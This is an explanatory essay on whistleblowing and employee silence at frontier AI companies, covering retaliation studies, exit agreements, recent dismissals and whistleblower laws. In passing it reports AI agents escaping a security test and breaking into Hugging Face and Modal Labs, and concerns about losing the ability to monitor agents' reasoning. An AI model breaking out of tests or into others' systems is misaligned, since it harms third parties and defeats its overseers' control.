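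The inequality is a simplification. Losing $2 million hurts someone with no other savings far more than someone with $20 million in the bank. Conscience can also be a reason for silence, since she may feel bound by her promise of confidentiality or by loyalty to her team. If she doubts her reading of the test, she can reasonably wait for another result, though the company may release the model in the meantime.

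### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Most of the evidence on whether employees suffer for speaking out comes from outside AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

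Dyck and his colleagues also found that money affects whether employees speak out. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These suits are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Other differences between industries may account for some of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that who speaks out depends on more than character.

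Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied fewer people in more detail. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each one, they spent up to three hours on interviews and press reports and recorded 58 facts. If the answer to a question was unclear for some cases, Beri and Baker gave a range, counting those cases first as "no" and then as "yes".

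| Outcome for the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |

At least 87% of these whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, though often not the only one. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some prospect of financial gain. Although they all spoke out, at least 43% had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Half of them first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% ended up taking it to someone outside.

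A sample of well-known successes can mislead, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. It leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose warnings failed. It could also overstate the rate of retaliation, because journalists like stories about persecuted employees. Suppose employers retaliate against 300 of every 1,000 whistleblowers, and 6% of those 300 become famous, compared with 2% of the other 700. Then 18 of the famous whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 14 did not. A researcher who studied only famous cases would find a retaliation rate of 56%, nearly double the true rate of 30%.

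The figure for moral motives has a similar problem. People speak when the left side of the inequality exceeds the right, so if punishment is likely and rewards are rare, nearly all those who speak will have strong consciences. This doesn't show that conscience is usually enough, because many equally moral colleagues may have weighed the same consequences and kept quiet. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by recording what was known about such colleagues, but they had too little information to publish.

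Some of their other results match those of studies that did not select for fame. In a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to receive 15–25% of any money recovered, the leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. The 57–67% figure may not hold at AI companies, but it is good evidence that retaliation is common enough for an employee to worry about.

It is less clear whether AI researchers have more to lose than other whistleblowers. Beri and Baker think they do, because the pay is very high and the industry is small and tight-knit. But a researcher whom several companies want to hire risks less by angering one of them. Both can be true, since a rival might gladly hire someone who left over a disagreement but hesitate to hire someone who had given secrets to a journalist.

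### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

A *non-disparagement clause* is a contract term that forbids a worker to criticise the employer, sometimes for life. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign one or lose shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers who write on AI policy, explain that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts that were already public.

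*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms. The company apologised once the terms became public and promised not to enforce them. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known of the provision, and that he was embarrassed. The news site Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature.

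The threat could have kept former staff quiet even if OpenAI never took any shares. In the example above, a 50% chance of losing $2 million adds $1 million to the expected cost of speaking. The agreement also forbade former staff to mention that it existed, so before May 2024 an outsider could not tell whether someone who left OpenAI without complaint was satisfied or had signed it.

Kokotajlo also signed the Right to Warn letter that followed in June, which asked AI companies to accept four principles:

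- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding shares.
- They would create an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
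- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee judge when the other channels have failed. Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy. A leaked description of a security weakness could help criminals, and a leaked design could help a less careful competitor. The signatories answered that a company with a trustworthy anonymous channel would seldom face such a disclosure. If they are right, the second principle largely removes the need for the fourth, provided staff trust the channel.

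### The October 2026 dismissals

The most recent dispute at OpenAI is about what staff may tell outside safety organisations. On 8 October 2026, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter contesting its reasons. The company had suspected them of leaking its closely guarded model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the outsider to auto-delete. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

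The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that the company dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

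Wang says she lost her job for having access to an executive's email. In her account, reported by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says the department did not remove it, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

All three believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak had argued for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and Balesni was working with people at other companies to preserve that ability. In their letter, the three denied being the source of a press report about designs that are harder to monitor. They said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals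 in open letter* reports. They asked OpenAI to preserve monitoring, let its researchers talk openly with others in the field, and keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter, but did not describe the breach. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that critical debate happened there every day. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said they were completing contracts with outside assessors.

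Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The three researchers had criticised it publicly while they worked there. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If OpenAI dismissed people merely for warning about AI risk, it could have done so earlier. Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR, even though it is giving METR's evaluators access similar to an employee's, so a strict rule against sharing architectures is not necessarily a pretext.

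Other evidence supports the researchers. OpenAI has published no finding that outsiders can check, and it dismissed three people with related safety roles at once while they were pressing it on a sensitive subject. The disappearing messages prove little either way, because people use that setting both to hide leaks and to protect their privacy. Outsiders can't yet know whether the dismissals were retaliation, but an independent reviewer who could read the investigation file and interview both sides could probably find out.

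Employees who remain at OpenAI have the same difficulty, and the uncertainty may discourage them from speaking. Suppose an engineer put the chance of being punished for a specific warning at 10% before the dismissals and 30% after them. With $3.5 million at stake, her expected cost rises from $350,000 to $1.05 million, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals. Wang said the message to colleagues was that they could be next "without being told why". Clear written rules on what staff may tell outside assessors would reduce this effect while still letting the company punish real leaks.

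Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar earlier case. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As in October, the two accounts conflict and the public cannot tell which is true.

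What happened to the three researchers is also consistent with specific warnings being riskier for employees than general ones. *Pacing the Frontier* had nearly 1,400 signatories by then, about 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies by Wang's estimate, with no reported penalties. But the dispute at OpenAI arose over the detailed technical exchanges that outsiders need to check whether a particular model is safe.

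### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's staff in Britain found in October 2026 that some of their contracts forbid them from ever criticising the company. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said she was breaking such a clause by speaking, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He objected that it had no exemption for a *protected disclosure*, a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids punishing a worker for making. He said he had complained formally to the company in September and nothing had changed.

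Current employees then checked their own contracts, and dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Two of them spoke anonymously to *The Washington Post*. One argued that the public deserves to know about harms from AI and that "often this is the only way that people find out", according to NDTV.

Google made some concessions. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said contracts for new hires no longer extend the ban beyond the end of employment. Google also said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels. The announced change did not alter existing contracts, so current employees have the executive's assurance but not the legal certainty they asked for.

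Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 already makes such clauses void to the extent that they would prevent a protected disclosure. One of the anonymous employees doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may have had a more ordinary reason, such as a standard template that nobody revised. But a void clause can still deter an employee from speaking out, because she has to know about section 43J, or pay a lawyer who does, before she can discount the lifetime ban in her contract.

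Section 43J also leaves much of the ban intact because it covers only disclosures of information about specified failures, such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. It may not protect a former employee who says that Google should not work with armies, since that is an opinion about a lawful business, or one who says only that the company is racing recklessly towards superintelligence. A former researcher who reveals that a named model failed a safety test has a better claim to protection, but she risks more if she is wrong about the law.

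### Dangers that break no rule

American whistleblower laws have mostly followed disasters. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its losses, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis. Both protect employees who report certain kinds of financial wrongdoing. No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, though New York's is an exception.

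Whistleblower law suits fraud much better than it suits AI. An accountant who finds false invoices can name the offence. Suppose an engineer had warned a government body in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents might escape from a security test, as they did the following month. It is unclear whether the law would have protected her, because running a risky test was not obviously illegal. Trade secret law has the same gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people give secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

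Legislators can close the gap by protecting people who report dangers that aren't illegal, or by making more of those dangers illegal. Recent laws and proposals use both methods.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks at frontier developers. They may report a specific and substantial danger to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that worsened the mental illness of a thousand users one at a time would probably not meet that definition. The law also might not protect someone like Jacob Coxon, whose job was not in safety.

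SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's other provisions. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Following the framework used to be voluntary but is now a legal duty, so an employee who reveals that the company broke it is reporting a violation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule could help people in the position of the three OpenAI researchers, if they had reported a qualifying danger to their managers. The law would probably not protect what they told METR, because METR is a private organisation.

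The European Union relies more on making dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Since August 2026, its Whistleblowing Directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former staff. They may go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act or if the public faces imminent danger. An engineer who is worried still has to make the harder judgment of whether the company's precautions fall short of what the Act requires.

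In Britain a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger must be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) the Employment Appeal Tribunal took this to mean more probable than not. A researcher who believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore fail the test, although most people would want to hear from her. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than those to an employer or regulator.

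The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies in the United States who report dangers directly. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A law for federal employees has used that wording for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. One of the three, Karl Koch, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, so they are advocates for such laws as well as analysts.

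| Law | Danger or wrongdoing that qualifies | Protected audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive with the AI Act | Breach of the AI Act | The company and authorities; the public in limited cases | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
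| Employment Rights Act, Britain | Crime, breach of a legal duty, likely danger to health or safety, and some others | Employer and regulators; the public under stricter conditions | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, United States | Substantial and specific danger, security weakness, or breach of federal law | Employer, federal agencies, Congress | Proposed; not passed by early November 2026 |

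Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Act was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a July vote to begin debating that bill fell short of the support it needed, 50 to 46, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine as expecting it to be settled together with the defence budget.

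Another proposal, a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would protect whistleblowers nationally and require safety audits, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. But it would also override state laws on model development for three years. The final wording would determine whether this affects the whistleblower provisions of SB 53.

OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The concern about trade secrets is weaker for laws that protect only reports to managers and officials, because an employee who gave a design to a journalist would still be liable.

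SB 53 and Grassley's bill make it safer for an employee to tell the government about a danger, but officials may then keep the information to themselves. An employee who wants to warn the public directly gets little help from either.

Grassley's bill also would not pay whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and Beri and Baker recommend larger rewards. Such rewards might work well for exposing companies that smuggle chips or lie to regulators. But someone who reports a lawful danger would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

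### Internal channels

Most employees who see a problem try to raise it inside the company first. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had done so before they approached the regulator. AIWI also reviewed six AI cases in which the whistleblower's name is public, and in all six the whistleblower raised the problem internally first. A good internal channel could therefore do more than any law about public disclosure, since it reaches people who would never consider calling a journalist.

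Outsiders know little about how well these channels work. AIWI rated six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) on whether they publish their whistleblowing policies and the results. All six disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, after the scandal over its exit agreements. None published results, such as how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. The ratings appear to predate some changes, since The Information reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI took further steps on their whistleblower policies. Another AIWI review, *AI labs' internal channels*, compared what seven companies disclose and found wide differences in what staff can report, how far the company protects them, and how independent the reviewers are.

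The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores the policies of eight companies. No company earned any points for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, or for giving staff a formal right to appeal against the outcome of an investigation. Only one earned any for promising feedback within three months. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive sets the same time limits. However, a company may sometimes score zero because it hasn't published its procedures. Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation, and the company described its investigation procedures to the institute privately, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

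Who receives a report also matters. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the matter went to court. A lawyer may be well placed to stop illegal retaliation, but her duty is to the company. An employee might reasonably prefer to report to someone who answers to the board and has the technical knowledge to assess an unexpected test result.

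AIWI's interviews with current and former staff suggest that many do not know, understand or trust their company's internal whistleblowing system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or what share held each view. Staff with complaints may also have been more willing to talk to an organisation for whistleblowers.

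AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger, anonymous survey that may give a better picture. It is for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the questions cover what concerns they could raise, what stops them, and how their company assesses reports. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. Every question is optional and respondents need not name their employer, so some frightened people should be willing to answer, but it will be harder to establish whom they represent. The survey includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors.

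Companies could also gain from better reporting channels. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer offences, but the result at least contradicts the idea that many complaints are a sign of a bad company.

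AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, and what share of the whistleblowers later left. More than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study already publish some statistics on whistleblowing cases. An engineer at a frontier company could use the figures AIWI asks for to estimate how likely a report is to change anything and how likely she is to lose her job for making it. For now, she has to guess from rumours and the few cases that reach the press.

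## Why colleagues stay silent together

Employees can keep quiet about a danger even when nobody would punish them for mentioning it. An engineer who sees an odd test result may notice that none of her colleagues seems worried and decide that it can't be serious. Her colleagues may be drawing the same conclusion from her apparent calm. Whistleblower laws and anonymous channels do little about this kind of silence, because they help people who think they have something to report, and the engineer no longer thinks she does.

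Experiments show that strangers in a waiting room stay silent together. The evidence is much weaker for frontier companies, where staff discuss AI risk in general quite openly. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 looks like a sudden break in such a silence, but it also has simpler explanations.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters let smoke in through a vent in the wall. They ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

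| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it, someone would have done so in $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, of the groups. Someone did so in only 38%, which implies that each student's chance of reporting it fell to about 15%.

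Students who had not reported the smoke told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. They called it steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suspected it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly (quoted in Grace, 2021). Nearly all claimed they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Latané and Darley inferred that each student had taken the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. In the groups of three, the others were calm partly because they were doing the same. The result is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many people privately doubt something and each wrongly thinks the others do not.

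Being in a group even made the smoke harder to notice. Students who were alone typically saw it within five seconds, but in groups the first person to see it took about 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people in groups keep their eyes on their work to avoid staring.

People may also leave a problem to someone else. *Bystander Apathy*, a forum post about these experiments, calls this diffusion of responsibility. In another of Darley and Latané's studies, students heard over an intercom what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see one another, so other people's calm expressions couldn't have misled them.

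Both effects could occur at a frontier company. Suppose 40 people have read a strange test result in a shared channel and nobody has commented. An engineer might conclude that the result is ordinary, or that the safety team is already looking into it.

Being reassured by calm colleagues is often reasonable. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 30% chance that a result shows a real fault, and that each colleague is half as likely to stay calm if the fault is real as if it isn't. If four colleagues independently examined the result and stayed calm, her estimate should fall to about 3% by Bayes' rule. But if they are calm only because everyone else is, their calm is almost no evidence and she should stay near 30%. She can find out which is the case by asking whether any of them has read the log.

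Groups do act when the danger is plain. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present. A fight in the street is much easier to recognise than smoke that might be steam, and much of the evidence about AI models is ambiguous in the way the smoke is. For example, a model that writes something evasive in its reasoning might be deceptive or just confused.

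### Whether AI has a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) applied the experiment to AI. He pointed out that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when they hear an alarm. He argued that this is because an alarm creates *common knowledge*. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so they can leave without looking frightened.

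Yudkowsky argued that there will be no fire alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. On this argument, researchers who wait for an undisputed sign will wait until it is too late to do much.

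Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had been saying what was socially expected of them. This anecdote comes from an opponent of their view, but his question was a good one. General reassurances are as easy to give as general warnings, and asking for a specific prediction shows how much thought is behind them.

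In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace disputed his account of how alarms work. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the participant who sat among calm actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people waited through a ringing alarm but left promptly once a person in a vest told them to. She suggested that alarms help by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving the cautious an excuse to leave. In dormitories and schools, an authority has also decided in advance that everyone must go.

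Her evidence on this point is weak. The professor who ran the filmed experiment told her that it was genuine but that his team had never written it up, and her other examples include a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms. But these examples are enough to show that an alarm doesn't reliably get a group to act. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people also obey alarms because schools drill them to do so from childhood. If that is right, a company could train its staff to treat a particular test result as an alarm, even if the result proved nothing by itself.

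Grace also doubted that fear of looking frightened explains the original result. The students who heard the seizure held back even though the other listeners couldn't see them. She listed similar situations that don't involve fear, such as correcting a professor's equation in front of a class or being the first to dance. People hesitate to do almost anything conspicuous that others are not doing, and a friend of hers called this being "groupstruck".

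Her most important disagreement with Yudkowsky was that she expected concern to build gradually. Someone mentions a worry half as a joke, a friend admits to sharing it, they look into it together, and each person who commits to it makes it less embarrassing for the next. She pointed out that concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA had grown without any single event that made it respectable. If concern does build this way, small changes could help a lot. People could discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in a large meeting, or cite surveys of researchers instead of their own judgement. A company could also give someone the authority to halt a project, as a fire warden can clear a building.

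Events since then mostly support Grace's view of what people are willing to say. Yudkowsky expected the discussion to stay in roughly its 2017 state until very near the end, but by August 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a public request for the means to slow down. He could reply that 2026 may be very near the end, as the companies partly believe.

His prediction that no sign would settle the argument has been more accurate. Another of his readers had suggested that a serious AI accident might serve as the alarm, and the attack on Hugging Face came close. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and later said that AI companies may have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Yet the people who signed a letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack disagreed about whether it was time to slow down.

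### Unspoken rules at work

Unlike strangers in a waiting room, colleagues have a boss, expect to see each other again and learn from one another what people at their company do not say. In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of how whole organisations fall silent. In their theory, silence begins with managers who fear criticism and believe that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, rarely ask for bad news and react badly when they get it. Employees talk to one another and come to share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and newcomers pick up this belief before they have tried speaking up themselves.

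Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed this up in 2003 by interviewing 40 employees, 34 of whom (85%) could recall at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Interviewees could give more than one reason. The most common, given by 30%, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Others were fear of damaging a relationship (27.5%), a belief that speaking up would do no good (25%), fear of punishment (22.5%) and not wanting to hurt someone else (20%).

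Fear of punishment ranked only fourth among the reasons for silence, which suggests that a company could end all retaliation and still hear little from its staff. The sample is too small to trust the exact order, since 30% is 12 people and 22.5% is nine. The interviewees' problems also included ordinary ones, such as an incompetent colleague, and someone who believes a model could kill people may care less about being called a complainer.

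James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) looked for the beliefs behind such silence, using interviews at a large technology company and surveys of employees elsewhere. They identified five rules that people follow without thinking about them:

- A boss will take criticism of a project as criticism of herself.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
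- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

People may bring these rules from earlier jobs and follow them even under a boss who has never punished anyone. In the surveys, people who believed in the rules more strongly kept quiet more often, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other influences such as the boss's openness. This makes it harder for a well-meaning executive to fix the problem by telling employees they can bring her their concerns.

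The rule that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up probably does the most harm in AI safety. The evidence is often ambiguous, a release may be days away, and nobody has a solution to some of the worst problems. Hubinger broke the rule when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A junior engineer with one strange transcript might decide to run more tests before telling anyone, and the model may be on sale by the time she has solid data.

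It is unclear how far this research applies to frontier companies. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed talked openly about an intelligence explosion, which doesn't suggest a climate of silence. But they were talking about AI in general, and none of the five rules forbids concern about humanity's future. The rules apply to specific warnings, such as an engineer saying that her boss's model isn't ready.

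### How silence can end suddenly

If people are waiting for one another, a small change can lead many of them to speak out. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a simple model in which each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before she does. His main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for speaking out.

Suppose each of 100 employees will speak up only after a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have spoken. In a second company, the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Only the first employee speaks there, because everyone else is waiting for at least two colleagues. An outsider would think that the first company was full of worried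 people and the second had one eccentric, although the companies differ by only one person's threshold.

More generally, let $F(r)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $r$ or lower. If $r$ people have spoken so far, the number rises to $F(r)$, and it stops rising when

$$r = F(r)$$

The spread of thresholds can matter more than the average. Suppose the 100 thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, only about four people speak. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. The wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, and enough of them speak to prompt the next group. A survey could therefore find the average employee equally willing to speak at two companies, even though almost no one would speak at one and almost everyone would at the other.

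In this model, an employee who reports a danger anonymously takes less risk, but if her colleagues never hear of the report, it does nothing to encourage them. A company could avoid this by telling staff how many people have raised the same concern. Punishing someone for speaking up discourages colleagues from doing the same. If one dismissal raised every threshold in the first example by 1, nobody would have a threshold of 0 and all 100 would stay silent.

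The economist Timur Kuran developed a similar idea in work on revolutions and in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Because people hide their real views, nobody can tell how close a society is to an upheaval, including those who will take part in it. After the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely.

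Kuran's citizens knew that they disliked the regime, whereas Latané and Darley's students said they had never believed there was a fire. A confidential survey will reveal hidden views like the citizens', but it won't reveal a danger that everyone has explained away, as the students did. To notice such a danger, someone has to look at the evidence before hearing what colleagues think. A company could ask several staff to assess a test result separately, in writing, before they discuss it.

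### Did the 2026 letter break a silence?

*Pacing the Frontier* seems at first to fit the model well. More than a thousand people, many of whom had said little in public, made the same request on the same day. The number surprised even close observers. Mowshowitz took it as strong evidence that support was greater than people like him had thought. Kuran would expect this kind of surprise when people have been hiding their views.

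The signature counts fit the model less well. The list had 1,134 names at launch on 28 July. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, so about 86% of those 1,324 names were public from the start. If many employees had been waiting to see whether colleagues would sign, many more should have signed once they could see 1,134 names, but only 190 were added in five days.

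The wave of signatures may have come earlier, before the letter was public. Organisers of such a letter can approach people privately and tell each one how many others have signed. They can also publish all the names together, so that nobody has to come forward alone. We can't tell from the counts whether this happened, because they begin at launch.

An earlier letter grew much more after it became public. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand. These employees were asking their own companies to resist the Pentagon, so they had more reason to wait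 for others to sign first. But the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shocked many people in the industry and may have persuaded some to sign regardless of what their colleagues did.

News could explain the July letter too. On 21 July, a week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. If the attack frightened a thousand people separately, they could all have signed without watching one another. But news and thresholds can also work together. In the second example above, only one employee speaks because nobody has a threshold of 1. If a frightening event lowers every threshold by 1, all 100 speak, so even a modest scare could produce a letter with many signatures.

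Employer approval is the other main alternative explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter. According to Andrew Trask's tally, reproduced by Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the launch, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, which had the lowest share, is also the only one of the three whose endorsement Mowshowitz does not mention in his account the next day.

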